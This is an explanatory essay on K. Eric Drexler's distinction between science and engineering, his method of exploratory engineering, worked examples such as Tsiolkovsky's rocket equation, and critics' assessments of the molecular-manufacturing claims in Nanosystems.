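# Drexler on Science, Engineering and Forecasting What Can Be Built

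## How does Drexler distinguish science from engineering?

K. Eric Drexler is an American engineer best known for proposing that machines could make products by guiding molecules into chosen positions. Drexler first called this molecular manufacturing and later atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler claimed to know a good deal about what such machines could do, although none existed at the time. The claim rests on a distinction between science and engineering, and on a method Drexler calls exploratory engineering, which means designing and analysing systems that nobody can yet make, in order to learn what future tools could produce.

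Drexler uses the distinction between science and engineering to explain how people can predict what some unbuilt machines will do. New technology often follows new discoveries, which nobody can foresee in detail without already having made them. But Drexler argues that some questions about future machines can be answered without any new discovery. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes a Drexler post that gives large rockets as an example. Early in the twentieth century, physicists understood rocket propulsion well, but manufacturers lacked the metalworking and engineering skill to build large aerospace vehicles. Someone with pencil and paper could have worked out roughly what such a vehicle could do, though the calculations would not have shown whether anyone would pay for one or in what year it would fly.

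Drexler developed these ideas over nearly three decades. *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced general readers to molecular machines. *Nanosystems* (1992), a revision of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, provided the technical analysis. An appendix on method also uses the name "theoretical applied science" for exploratory engineering. Drexler then wrote about science and engineering on a blog, Metamodern, which started in December 2008 (KurzweilAI, *Drexler launches Metamodern blog*, 2008). *Radical Abundance* (2013) gives the fullest account for general readers.

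### Opposite flows of information

On Metamodern, Drexler called science and engineering "antiparallel". Both deal with mass, energy, molecules and physical law, but they work in opposite directions. *Radical Abundance*, as excerpted in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, explains this with three levels: physical things at the bottom, concrete descriptions in the middle, and abstractions at the top.

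Drexler describes scientific inquiry as moving upward from physical things to abstract theories. The physical things might be grazing herds on a savannah or gas clouds in a distant galaxy. Scientists use binoculars, radio telescopes and other instruments to gather information about them and record it in forms that people can share. They use these records to develop theories about how the world works, then test the theories against later records. Theories that survive tend to be simple, broad and precise, and they agree with the data. Drexler's standard case is Newtonian mechanics, which covers every mass, force and motion and gives exact predictions. This exactness also allowed precise observations to expose its flaws.

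Engineering design starts with a concept for a whole system, such as a liquid-fueled rocket, and works down to specifications for tanks, pumps and nozzles. Tools then shape metal to those specifications. Scientists use instruments such as microscopes to extract information from matter, whereas engineers use tools such as milling machines to put information into it. When a description doesn't match a physical object, a scientist corrects the description, while an engineer reworks the object.

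Science and engineering also differ in how closely the levels have to match. Drexler wrote on Metamodern that science ideally seeks a theory that exactly fits every description, whereas engineering needs a system that performs at least as well as the concept requires, so the engineer has to satisfy an inequality rather than an equation. A theory of steel cable should give the correct breaking load, but a designer who must lift ten tonnes only needs a cable whose breaking load is certainly above ten tonnes, and many cables meet that requirement. Most of Drexler's other contrasts follow from this freedom to exceed the requirement.

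### What counts as success

One difference is the value of alternatives. In an excerpt on Farnam Street, Drexler observes that if three hypotheses about an elephant's ancestry all look plausible, at least two must be wrong, and a fourth would only deepen the uncertainty. If car engineers have three workable designs for a suspension, they can presumably use any of them, and a fourth lowers the risk of the project. An outsider who sees engineers undecided among options may wrongly conclude that they do not know what they are doing.

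Science and engineering also differ in scope. Physicists want the Standard Model, their theory of fundamental particles and forces, to apply to everything, while the designer of a liquid-cooled nozzle only needs a concept that suits one kind of rocket engine.

Scientists value precise predictions partly because they are easy to refute. Engineers care more about design margin, the spare capacity that keeps a system working when estimates are somewhat off. Drexler imagines predictions that may be wrong by 10 percent for reasons nobody understands well. This gives a scientist a puzzle to solve, but an engineer can add a 50 percent margin and carry on. For example, a beam that must carry 100 tonnes and is designed to carry 150 will still carry 135 if its real strength is 10 percent less than calculated. The engineer has to know that the error is about 10 percent, because no margin protects against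 an effect whose size nobody has bounded.

Failure also counts for less in engineering than in science. A single failed prediction can refute a scientific theory with a long record of success, but an engineering concept can be vindicated by one working design after any number of failed versions. For example, one aeroplane that flew was enough to show that heavier-than-air flight was possible, however many earlier machines had crashed. Even Lord Kelvin, one of the great physicists of the nineteenth century, was wrong about such flight, as Drexler's ally Chris Phoenix points out in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*.

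Drexler warns against judging designs as though they were theories. A theory that someone can adjust to fit any data predicts nothing, but an adjustable design can meet more requirements. The parts of the Saturn V moon rocket fitted together because engineers could adjust each one. An early design may therefore leave a million parameters open without being vague in the way a bad theory is. This seems right for rockets and cars, where engineers have set those parameters many times. But if nobody has ever completed a machine of a given kind, critics may doubt that anyone can set them.

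### "For all" and "there exists"

These contrasts rest on a point of logic, which Drexler states in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*. A universal physical theory has the form "for all potential physical systems", and an engineering design has the form "there exists a potential physical system". In symbols, the theory claims ∀s T(s), meaning that every system s behaves as T describes, and the design claims ∃s D(s), meaning that at least one system s does the job D. One counterexample is enough to disprove the universal claim, but a failed example doesn't disprove the existence claim, which one working example is enough to prove.

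Someone who says that no machine could ever do a given task is making a universal claim about all possible machines, and finding a fault in one machine does not establish it. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, published on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler, accepts the existence claim that functional devices can operate at the level of single molecules, because living cells are full of them. Jones and Drexler disagree about the particular kind of machine that Drexler proposed.

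Cells exist, so anyone can examine them as an example. An unbuilt design is only a description, so its author has to argue from general laws that the system would work. The claim that such a system can exist is only as reliable as those laws, the calculations and the list of effects they include. Drexler's logic does reduce how much a designer has to show, since one design is enough and it need not be the best, but the standard of proof for that design stays the same.

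### The same gaps in knowledge, different verdicts

A scientist and an engineer can agree about every known fact and still disagree about whether a project is feasible. In Drexler's account, the scientist is trained to look past established knowledge and so sees endless unknowns around a problem, while the engineer looks for a solution that relies only on what people already know.

When Drexler wrote in 2013, researchers had long studied weather, the folding of membrane proteins and the packing of molecules into crystals, but had only partly solved these problems. Each is a spontaneous process that nobody designed to be predictable. Engineers, by contrast, can choose well-understood parts whose interactions they can calculate or test, add margins for error, and divide the system into modules that shield one another from disturbance. If they cannot predict how an arbitrary molecule will crystallise,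 they may be able to design a machine that does not rely on crystallisation.

The early history of aviation supports this up to a point. *Flying*'s review of David Bloor's *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* recounts how scientists and mathematicians in England and Germany worked from 1909 to 1930 to understand how wings produce lift. Meanwhile, manufacturers built tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about the explanation. But they could fly what they built and discard what failed, which nobody can do when analysing a machine that cannot yet be made.

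Phoenix, writing as research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, concludes from this distinction that scientists should check an exploratory design for specific errors and, if they find none, say "I don't know" and wait for engineers to try it. Phoenix concedes that scientists need not accept a design merely because they have found no fault in it. Asking for specific objections is reasonable, but a design can also be wrong because it omits an effect, and checking the existing calculations would not reveal that error.

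Drexler extends the argument from individuals to institutions with a parable about cars. Researchers who study an elephant can work separately, one on the trunk and another on the legs, and their findings will fit together because the animal is already in one piece. If a country without cars organised car research in the same way, with each group free to follow its curiosity, it might get excellent papers on wheels and combustion, but nobody would be responsible for making a given engine fit a given chassis. Drexler contrasts the Human Genome Project, which "began with an elephant", with the Apollo programme, which began with a conceptual design for the whole system and needed extremely tight coordination. He allows that small independent teams can design simple devices, so the claim covers only products as integrated as a passenger jet.

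Drexler's parable is aimed at the field of nanotechnology. In a Metamodern post quoted in Futurismic's *Science vs. engineering*, he complains that the field grew out of chemistry, biology and the study of materials and surfaces, which have no tradition of debating conceptual designs for complex systems. The Space Review connects this complaint to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US federal research programme. Drexler had a stake in the matter, as the historian Patrick McCray noticed. In *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013), McCray found the borders between science and engineering fascinating but was more intrigued by a larger "process of rehabilitation". Drexler's stake does not make his distinction false, but it is a reason to test it on cases outside nanotechnology.

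### Engineers in the wind tunnel

Drexler writes that "in engineering, the fewer experiments, the better," but aeronautical engineers have often needed many. In the preface to his manual on aircraft propellers, Henry Watts (1920) warned that readers hoping for a strictly mathematical theory would be disappointed, and offered instead to teach them to design a propeller for actual use. From 1916 to 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tested propellers to gather data that designers could use, work that Vincenti (1990) made into a case study. One early round covered 48 model propellers. Because wind tunnel models are smaller than real propellers, the results also had to carry over to full size, and Durand and Lesley (1926) compared tunnel results with flight measurements in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*.

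Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of engineering, saw a theory fail as a design tool first-hand. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) describes work at a supersonic wind tunnel between 1946 and 1948. Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had just calculated the drag of triangular wings with a theory that treated air as frictionless. The calculation implied that designers could cut drag by moving the wing's ridge, its thickest line, well forward. Vincenti's team built one wing with the ridge 20 percent of the way back from the front edge and another with it at 50 percent. The wing with the forward ridge had more drag, the opposite of what Puckett's calculation predicted.

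The team suspected friction. Air next to a wing flows smoothly at first and then becomes turbulent, which increases drag. Nobody could reliably calculate where the change would happen, so the engineers coated the wings with a mixture that was mainly glycerin, ran the wind tunnel for up to 20 minutes, and dusted the surfaces with talcum powder. Turbulent air dries a surface faster, so the powder stuck only where the flow had stayed smooth and the coating was still wet. Smooth flow covered about a quarter of the forward-ridge wing and three quarters of the other. The pressure pattern that made the forward ridge attractive in theory had also caused turbulence.

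This case partly supports Drexler and partly counts against him. Vincenti's team had also calculated the total drag assuming turbulent flow everywhere. One wing had drag well below that figure, and the other slightly above it. A designer who assumed the worst and added a margin would have had a usable estimate for either wing, but one who picked the forward ridge to save drag would have picked the worse wing. Existing theory could thus support a cautious claim about a wing's minimum performance, but would mislead anyone who used it to choose the best wing. Even the cautious claim depended on years of experience with slower aircraft, which had taught engineers that friction mattered.

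### Where the boundary blurs

Others had drawn similar distinctions before Drexler. The historian Edwin Layton argued in 1971 that American technologists had become a "mirror-image twin" of the scientific community, with their own goals and values, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Edwin T. Layton, Jr*. The National Research Council's *Science and Engineering* (1985) described two cultures that share a mathematical language but attach different meanings to it. It found no adequate general theory of how the two relate and recommended studying cases. One case is Max Munk, a gifted German-trained engineer who prized mathematical theory and became a division chief at the Langley aeronautical laboratory in 1926. Within a year, the division's engineers revolted and forced Munk to resign. Everyone involved was an engineer, so the difference in outlook does not exactly match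 the division between the professions.

Philosophers of technoscience go further. By technoscience they mean research that uses theories as tools to gain control over phenomena and produces a new capability as its result. *Science vs. Technoscience* (Nordmann, Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues, 2011) gives growing carbon nanotubes as an example. Researchers who do this typically report, in effect, "We made a nano-widget", without testing a hypothesis about nature or building a product to a specification. Much laboratory nanotechnology is like this, and it does not obviously fit into a division between inquiry and design. Nordmann and colleagues likewise treat their own categories as ideal types, which are sharp in analysis but cannot be used to sort many actual research practices.

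Drexler can agree with much of this. *Radical Abundance* calls inquiry and design "perfectly distinct as concepts, but often interwoven in practice". Chemical engineers run experiments every day to improve production processes, and physicists did large-scale engineering to build the Large Hadron Collider. On Metamodern, Drexler proposed sorting mixed projects by purpose. A project is science if its intended result is a better model of what exists, and engineering if its intended result is a new product, process or design methodology.

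The purpose test does not clearly classify the work on Vincenti's wings as science or engineering. The team wanted knowledge because aircraft designers would need it. Vincenti calls such work "engineering science" and places it between the two. Exploratory engineering is also hard to classify, since by Drexler's account it produces knowledge, not artifacts, and the knowledge is about things that do not exist. Phoenix says Drexler was doing "neither engineering nor science, but something in between".

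If real projects mix inquiry and design, calling a project "engineering" cannot show that existing knowledge is enough to complete it. Someone has to go through the design and check whether established science already answers the question each part raises. Drexler's defenders also cannot dismiss an objection because it comes from a scientist with a scientist's habits, since one unanswered question about nature may be enough to stop the machine from working. Puckett's wing was an engineering problem in its purpose from the start, but it still contained a question about turbulence that took a wind tunnel, glycerin and talcum powder to answer.

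## How can a design show what is possible before anyone can build it?

In "Predicting and Projecting", the third chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler separates what is possible from what people will achieve. Natural law limits what is possible, but what people achieve, and how soon, also depends on where they start and on events such as funding decisions, lucky experiments and wars. Projecting a technology means working out what natural law would let it do, while predicting it means saying which path its developers will take and how fast. Drexler mostly declines to predict. He keeps this distinction in *Radical Abundance*. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler sets aside the consequences of human actions to study "the timeless implications of known physical law".

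In a foreword reprinted in Drexler's *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky explains that detailed prediction fails over long periods because anyone who could see clearly which techniques would work fifty years from now could probably make them work much sooner. A projection concerns what a machine would do if it existed, so it doesn't need that foresight.

Drexler's two early books hold projections to different standards. According to conversation notes that Open Philanthropy (2015) published, *Engines* discussed a wider range of possibilities with a less conservative standard of proof, while *Nanosystems* argued more strictly for a narrower range of manufacturing systems. The stricter procedure goes roughly as follows:

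1. Choose a function, such as lifting a payload into orbit.
2. Use only established physics.
3. Pick a design whose behaviour is easy to calculate, even if better designs probably exist.
4. Add margins that cover the likely errors in the calculation.
5. Check each way the design could fail, and reject it if any serious doubt remains.
6. Read the result as a lower bound, a performance that future technology could at least reach.

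### Choosing a design for the sake of the calculation

The restriction to established physics excludes many things, and Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, gives wormholes and long-range weather forecasts as examples. A wormhole design would depend on theory too new to trust, and much better forecasts would need new science as well as better engineering. Szabo adds that new discoveries could not invalidate designs based on thoroughly tested theories. That seems too strong, because a designer can apply a sound theory to the wrong case or leave out an effect, as Puckett did with friction, and later research may expose the mistake.

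The third step is the least like normal engineering. For molecular machines, Drexler chose stiff parts with dense networks of strong chemical bonds. Drexler (2013) explains in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that small errors in the estimated forces hardly affect such parts. They also have few ways to fold, so modelling them doesn't require comparing many nearly equal energies, as predicting a protein's shape does. But Drexler concedes that stiff parts will be among the hardest to synthesise. Chemists can more easily make flexible, folding molecules, which are harder to model. For now, researchers have to choose between designs a laboratory could soon aim for and designs they can analyse with confidence.

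A safety margin has to suit the quantity it protects. If a beam is 10 percent weaker than calculated, it can carry 10 percent less, which a design can easily tolerate. Molecular parts are more sensitive to error because heat constantly jostles them and can knock them into a wrong position if the energy barrier in the way is too low. Drexler typically asks for a barrier above 50 kBT, where kBT measures thermal energy at temperature T. The chance that one jostle crosses a 50 kBT barrier is about e^−50, or 2 in 10^22. At an assumed 10^13 jostles a second, one part would slip about once in 16 years. If the true barrier were 10 percent lower, at 45 kBT, the part would slip about every 40 days, or about 150 times as often. The designer therefore has to apply the margin to the barrier itself, making it higher than the calculation requires.

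For the fifth step, Drexler sets out two rules in Appendix A of *Nanosystems*, which Phoenix quotes. One rejects any device that would break a law of physics, such as the second law of thermodynamics. The stricter rule also rejects devices without adequate support, including any that need materials stronger than those known or described by accepted models. It will exclude some devices that would have worked, but this does little harm when the aim is a lower bound, because it only makes the bound lower than it could have been. Accepting a device that fails could make the bound false.

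An upper bound is harder to establish than a lower bound, because it has to hold for every possible design, while a lower bound needs only one that works. Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology* therefore presents its imagined factory as a description of capabilities and predicts that people will find better ways to do the same things.

Appendix A of *Nanosystems* also compares exploratory design with ordinary engineering. A factory must be able to make an ordinary product now, at a price and performance that buyers will accept. An exploratory design only has to be makeable with some future set of tools. Its designer can therefore use a part that is heavier or slower than necessary if that makes the calculation safer, and can omit details that someone could later fill in without changing the result. But the designer cannot test the design, and has to rely on margins and critics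 to guard against a forgotten effect.

### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

Drexler's model case is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who showed how a rocket could reach orbit decades before anyone could build one. John Walker, reviewing *Radical Abundance* on Fourmilab, writes that Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance systems, but could show that they broke no physical law and that known materials would suffice. Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation and proposed hydrogen and oxygen as propellants in 1903. Walker also dates the idea of multiple stages to that year, but Tsiolkovsky's treatise on multistage "rocket trains" appeared only in 1929.

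The equation is:

Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

Δv is the total change in speed the rocket can give itself, and v_e is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket. The rocket's mass is m0 with full tanks and m1 after the propellant has burned. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, of which roughly 7.8 is orbital speed and 1.6 makes up for gravity and air resistance during the climb. Hydrogen and oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s in a vacuum. The mass ratio m0/m1 is then e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, so tanks, engines and payload can make up only 12 percent of the fueled rocket's mass. If two stages each supply half the speed, each needs a ratio of only about 2.9, because the second stage does not have to accelerate the empty first one.

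The equation does not give the weight of the tanks and engines. Suppose, for illustration, that they make up 12 percent of the rocket's mass at each ignition. A single stage then has no room for a payload. With two stages, each burn leaves 34 percent of the mass at ignition, and discarding the tanks and engines reduces that to 22 percent. After two burns, about 5 percent of the launch mass reaches orbit as payload.

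| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio, single stage | Mass ratio, each of two stages | Payload with two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 km/s | 8.5 | 2.9 | 5.0% |
| 3.96 km/s (10 percent lower) | 10.7 | 3.3 | 3.4% |
| 1 km/s | 12,000 | 110 | none |

A 10 percent error in the exhaust speed shrinks the payload but does not change the conclusion. But with an exhaust speed of 1 km/s, which is generous for gunpowder, a single-stage rocket weighing a tonne would have only about 83 grams left for its tanks, engines and payload.

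The figures of 4.4 and 9.4 km/s come from engines and flights that did not exist in 1903, but a physicist of the time could have checked whether they were reasonable. Orbital speed follows from Newton's law of gravity. Chemists had already measured the heat that burning hydrogen releases, about 13.4 million joules for each kilogram of steam. If all of that energy went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 5.2 km/s, so reaching 4.4 km/s would take a good engine but is physically possible. On the assumptions above, the two-stage rocket would carry some payload at any exhaust speed above about 2.2 km/s, which takes less than a fifth of the available energy. At 4.4 km/s, doubling the allowance for gravity and air resistance would still leave a payload of about 2.8 percent, and the share of tanks and engines could nearly triple before there was no room for payload.

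These margins are wide, but they cover only the problems included in the calculation. The engine also needs cooling, because the flame is hotter than the melting point of steel, and the rocket needs guidance. The designs for cooling and guidance must each pass their own analysis. In the post that Futurismic quotes, Drexler says that early engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures with reasonable accuracy, and that those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

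### Why more options can mean more confidence

Molecular manufacturing depends on many more unfamiliar things working than Tsiolkovsky's rocket did, and a long chain of plausible steps usually makes a weak argument. If a project has twenty necessary steps, each with an independent 70 percent chance of success, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.7^20, or under 0.1 percent. Minsky compares this kind of reasoning to a tall, slender tower, and advises supporting each important step in several ways before starting the next.

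Suppose each of the twenty steps has three independent routes, and each route has a 70 percent chance of working. A step now fails only if all three routes fail, which has a probability of 0.3^3, or 2.7 percent. The chance that every step succeeds is (1 − 0.027)^20, or about 58 percent. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) retells a similar example from Drexler's *Nanosystems*. A device needs a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. If there are ten independent options for each, and each option has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that all five needs can be met is 99.5 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for molecular machines.

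An engineer can therefore be unsure which pump to use but nearly sure that some pump will work. But the gain depends on the routes failing independently. Suppose each route in the twenty-step project still has a 70 percent chance of working, but each step also has a 10 percent chance of an error that defeats all three of its routes together. The chance of completing the project drops from 58 percent to about 10 percent. If the three routes always fail together, the extra routes add nothing and the chance returns to under 0.1 percent. An error that affects the entire design also limits the chance of success. If every option relies on the same model of friction, and that model has a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong, adding options cannot raise the chance of success above 80 percent.

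Freitas and Merkle mention this problem only briefly, when they say that alternatives may not all share "the same identified flaw". They argue that positioning molecules would fail only if every possible robotic arm proved infeasible, and that the number of possible arms is vast. But a thousand arms that depend on one kind of joint would all fail if that joint didn't work. Alternatives help most when they differ in materials, chemistry or how they move.

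The arithmetic also assumes that any working pump will fit any working motor. Freitas and Merkle observe that *Nanosystems* offered several solutions to each fundamental problem but never chose one specific design for an assembler, a general-purpose building machine. Having several good options for each part is evidence that some combination works, but only a complete design would show whether, for example, a pump's vibration disturbs the sensor next to it.

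### Working backwards to present tools

A machine that would work once finished may still be impossible to build. A finished stone arch stands on its own, for example, but a half-built one falls unless scaffolding supports it. Drexler looks for a way to build such a machine by backward chaining. The planner starts from the goal, asks what situation could come one step before it, then what could come before that, and continues until a step is within reach of present abilities.

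In a passage from *Nanosystems* that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler contrasts planning backward from a goal with forward chaining, or taking whatever next step might lead toward it. Researchers often work forward without a fixed goal, choosing projects that look interesting, important and fundable. By a loose standard they cannot fail, because any result counts as success. Engineers commonly plan backward from a product, but usually to parts and procedures that already exist. Drexler argues that for molecular manufacturing, the intermediate steps have to be whole technologies.

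The last chapter of *Nanosystems* follows such a chain. It starts with factories that work with stiff, diamond-like materials and moves back through smaller and simpler versions to softer machines that operate in liquid. The earliest stage includes molecular blocks that come together through random thermal motion. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on assembler designs, likened an intermediate design to the last base camp on a mountain. The camp should be close enough to the summit that the final climb is clearly possible, but much easier to reach than the summit. Freitas and Merkle warn against assuming that the summit is near because it can be glimpsed.

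### Why laws alone do not give a yes

The physicist David Deutsch counts a task as possible only if a machine that performs it could be built. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) defines a constructor as anything that can bring about a transformation and remain able to do it again, such as a catalyst or, approximately, a factory. He would call a task impossible if the laws of nature allowed its constructor to keep working once it existed but gave no way to make one from naturally occurring resources. By this standard, proving that a molecular factory is possible requires the backward chain as well as showing that the finished factory would run.

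Deutsch also gives a reason why a design is needed. Physicists usually describe the world by a starting state and laws that determine what happens next. Laws conceived this way can show that a task is impossible, as they do for perpetual motion, so inventors don't have to find the fault in every new machine. But Deutsch argues that they cannot establish that a task is possible until someone has designed a constructor for it. He lists controlled fusion, universal quantum computers and Drexler's molecular assemblers among the tasks in dispute, and says such disputes have had more to do with the participants' intuitions than with science.

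Deutsch hopes to close this gap with new laws that would directly specify which tasks are possible. In 2012 these were mostly conjectures, and none settled whether anyone could build an assembler. Design therefore remains the way to show that a task is possible when neither nature nor engineers have yet performed it, but a design shows this only if it would really work.

### What a lower bound leaves open

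A sound design may look little like the machine that people eventually build. The rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 burned kerosene, and no hydrogen-fuelled stage reached orbit until 1963. Tsiolkovsky's calculation did not have to identify the best or easiest fuel, so this does not count against it. Drexler also replaced one of his own designs. *Engines* described tiny self-replicating assemblers, but he later judged them needlessly complex and preferred factory-like systems.

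Costs depend partly on prices, wages and competing products, which physics does not determine. A design can limit how much energy and raw material a process uses, but estimating profit requires further assumptions. Szabo proposed stating these assumptions openly in "exploratory business plans", and wrote one for mining gold on Mars that assumed Mars has ores as good as those of prehistoric Earth.

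Dates are even harder to predict. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* says that people can only guess at technology timetables, because no law of nature gives them. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle thought an assembler could plausibly be developed in one to two decades. More than two decades later, nobody has built one. A feasibility argument could not have made their estimate reliable, and the missed date does not prove that assemblers are impossible.

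Showing that something is feasible also doesn't give anyone a reason to build it. Walker suggests that, with unlimited money and a few decades, engineers could surely build a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator, yet nobody is building one. Computer chips advanced because each generation sold well enough to pay for the next. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* points out that learning what is possible can even make the future seem less certain. The prospect of molecular manufacturing makes a mid-twenty-first century heavily polluted by old-style industry look unlikely, but it opens so many other possibilities that people may feel they know less than before.

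## Did the method work for nanotechnology?

Drexler's most detailed use of exploratory engineering is *Nanosystems*. The book gives figures for what the molecular factories it describes could do, so critics have had specific claims to check.

### What *Nanosystems* claimed

The central process is mechanosynthesis, meaning chemical synthesis in which a machine positions the reacting molecules. The book opens with a list of capabilities that Drexler considered physically possible and practically realisable. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, goes through the list, which includes:

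- positioning reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms
- more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per device per second
- assembling 1 kg of products in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours
- production systems that could double their own capital stock in the same time

These figures are consistent with each other. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. A single device placing a million atoms a second would take over a trillion years to assemble it, so the factory needs about 5 × 10^15 devices. Rintamaki puts the robotic arm in *Nanosystems* at 4 million atoms. If the arms were carbon, all the factory's arms together would weigh only about 0.4 grams, which leaves plenty of room for conveyors, computers and cooling. But if each arm placed only one atom a second, the factory would need 400 kg of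 arms to work at the same pace.

Drexler chose stiff, diamond-like parts because their behaviour is easy to calculate, and stiffness also helps with accuracy. Heat makes every part vibrate. For a part that behaves like a spring, the typical displacement is

σ = √(kBT/k_s)

where k_s is the stiffness. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a displacement of about 0.02 nanometres. A part a hundred times softer would move by 0.2 nanometres, enough to put a molecule next to the wrong atom. The calculation also tolerates error, since a part 10 percent less stiff than expected vibrates only about 5 percent more.

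Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a critic of Drexler, thought diamond was a very good choice for another reason. In a comment on Soft Machines, he explained that a hydrogen-covered diamond surface is one of the few that keep a regular pattern with no unused bonds, so a machine could work on it one site at a time.

### Smalley's fingers

The best-known attack came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of what they held.

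Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003). Drexler wrote that none of his proposals had such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, and the molecule's atoms would stay in position because they were bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, also work without fingers.

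Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that enzymes need water, so an assembler that used them could not make steel, silicon or anything else that living things cannot make. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would carry the molecules, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would serve the function of the solvent in ordinary chemistry. Holding the molecules apart until they were needed would also prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that would work reliably probably made up "a very, very short list".

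Drexler was right about Smalley's "fingers" objection. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that even Moriarty thought Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis. Smalley's argument about water was also too strong. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) points out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment.

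Smalley's remark about the short list is more serious, because the factory needs enough reliable reactions to make all its own parts. An existence claim doesn't require every reaction to work, and Drexler told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle tried to supply a sufficient list of reactions for diamond. They proposed nine molecular tools and calculated that the tools could build diamond and one another. According to Rintamaki, nobody has published an experiment that directly follows up their study.

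### What the calculations leave out

Richard Jones, the physicist who wrote Soft Machines, found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*. But he complained that many vital components remained "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out mechanism, and that Drexler's estimates of other quantities involved considerable uncertainty.

Cells prove that molecular machines can work, and Drexler argued that engineers should be able to build better ones. *The future of nanotechnology* summarises his reasoning: evolution was limited to soft materials and accidental designs. But in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded, Jones said that biological machines run on different principles. They assemble themselves and move by using the random jostling of molecules, which stiff machinery has to resist. Cells are therefore good evidence for soft molecular machines but much weaker evidence for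 tiny diamond gears and bearings.

Jones (2006), in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, turned these doubts into research questions, one of which concerns friction. Where Jones could compare the sliding friction in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations of moving atoms, the book's figures were much too low. A design margin might cover this kind of error. If friction rises in proportion to speed, the heat it produces rises with the square of the speed. A factory with ten times the expected friction could then produce the same heat by running about a third as fast, and the kilogram would take about nine hours instead of three.

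Running more slowly would not help with another problem Jones raised. Atoms on a clean surface often rearrange themselves into a pattern that simple models do not predict, and experimenters have found small diamond clusters coated with graphite-like carbon. Molecular gears have strained bonds and a lot of surface. If a gear's teeth rearranged into some other structure, the design would no longer have a gear, and a margin of extra strength or power would not make up for having omitted this effect.

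The electric motor in *Nanosystems* combines several of these difficulties. It moves charge by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets electrons cross a narrow gap between parts that don't touch. The current typically changes about tenfold for each 0.1 nanometres of gap, so a vibration of 0.02 nanometres would change it by a factor of about 1.6. A motor might tolerate that, but Jones wanted someone to specify its materials and test the design atom by atom. He also asked how a factory could take in raw materials while keeping out stray water and oxygen, which would damage its working surfaces. Pumps in cell membranes select molecules well, but they don't have to be anywhere near perfect.

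Chris Phoenix replied that for many applications the particular chemistry matters less than the ability to do engineering design. Moriarty objected that the chemistry is the "machine language" of the whole system, and he expected similar surface problems in every proposed material. If so, the materials share a flaw that adding more options would not fix. Rintamaki is more favourable to Drexler and thinks *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with several of Jones's criticisms, including those about vibration and error correction. Jones agreed that Drexler had the right method for vibration, but Drexler had applied it only to the tip of one arm, and Jones wanted simulations of whole machines whose supports also shook.

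### Getting from soft machines to stiff ones

A diamond factory would be well suited to making parts for another diamond factory, but the first one would have to be built some other way. Drexler's answer, which he repeated to Smalley, is a chain of intermediate technologies, planned backward from the goal. The first to be built would be self-assembled machines that work in liquid.

Jones could not see how the chain would get from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones, because the two need incompatible environments and design philosophies. Freitas and Merkle avoid that transition by starting with scanning probe microscopes, whose sharp tips can already move single atoms, but Moriarty's objections about surfaces then apply from the first step. Some materials fall between the two extremes. The National Research Council's review mentions synthetic chains of linked amino acids that hold specific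 rigid shapes and might serve as building blocks for precise three-dimensional objects. These materials make the gap look less absolute, though nobody has used them to build hard, dry machines.

### Possible is not soon

The economist Robin Hanson accepted Drexler's physics but disputed the timing. Hanson guessed on Overcoming Bias in 2013 that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant pace, that leaves roughly 60 to 240 years, and Hanson estimated one to three centuries. The only argument he saw for Drexler's scenario of a sudden arrival was that a finished factory would work quickly.

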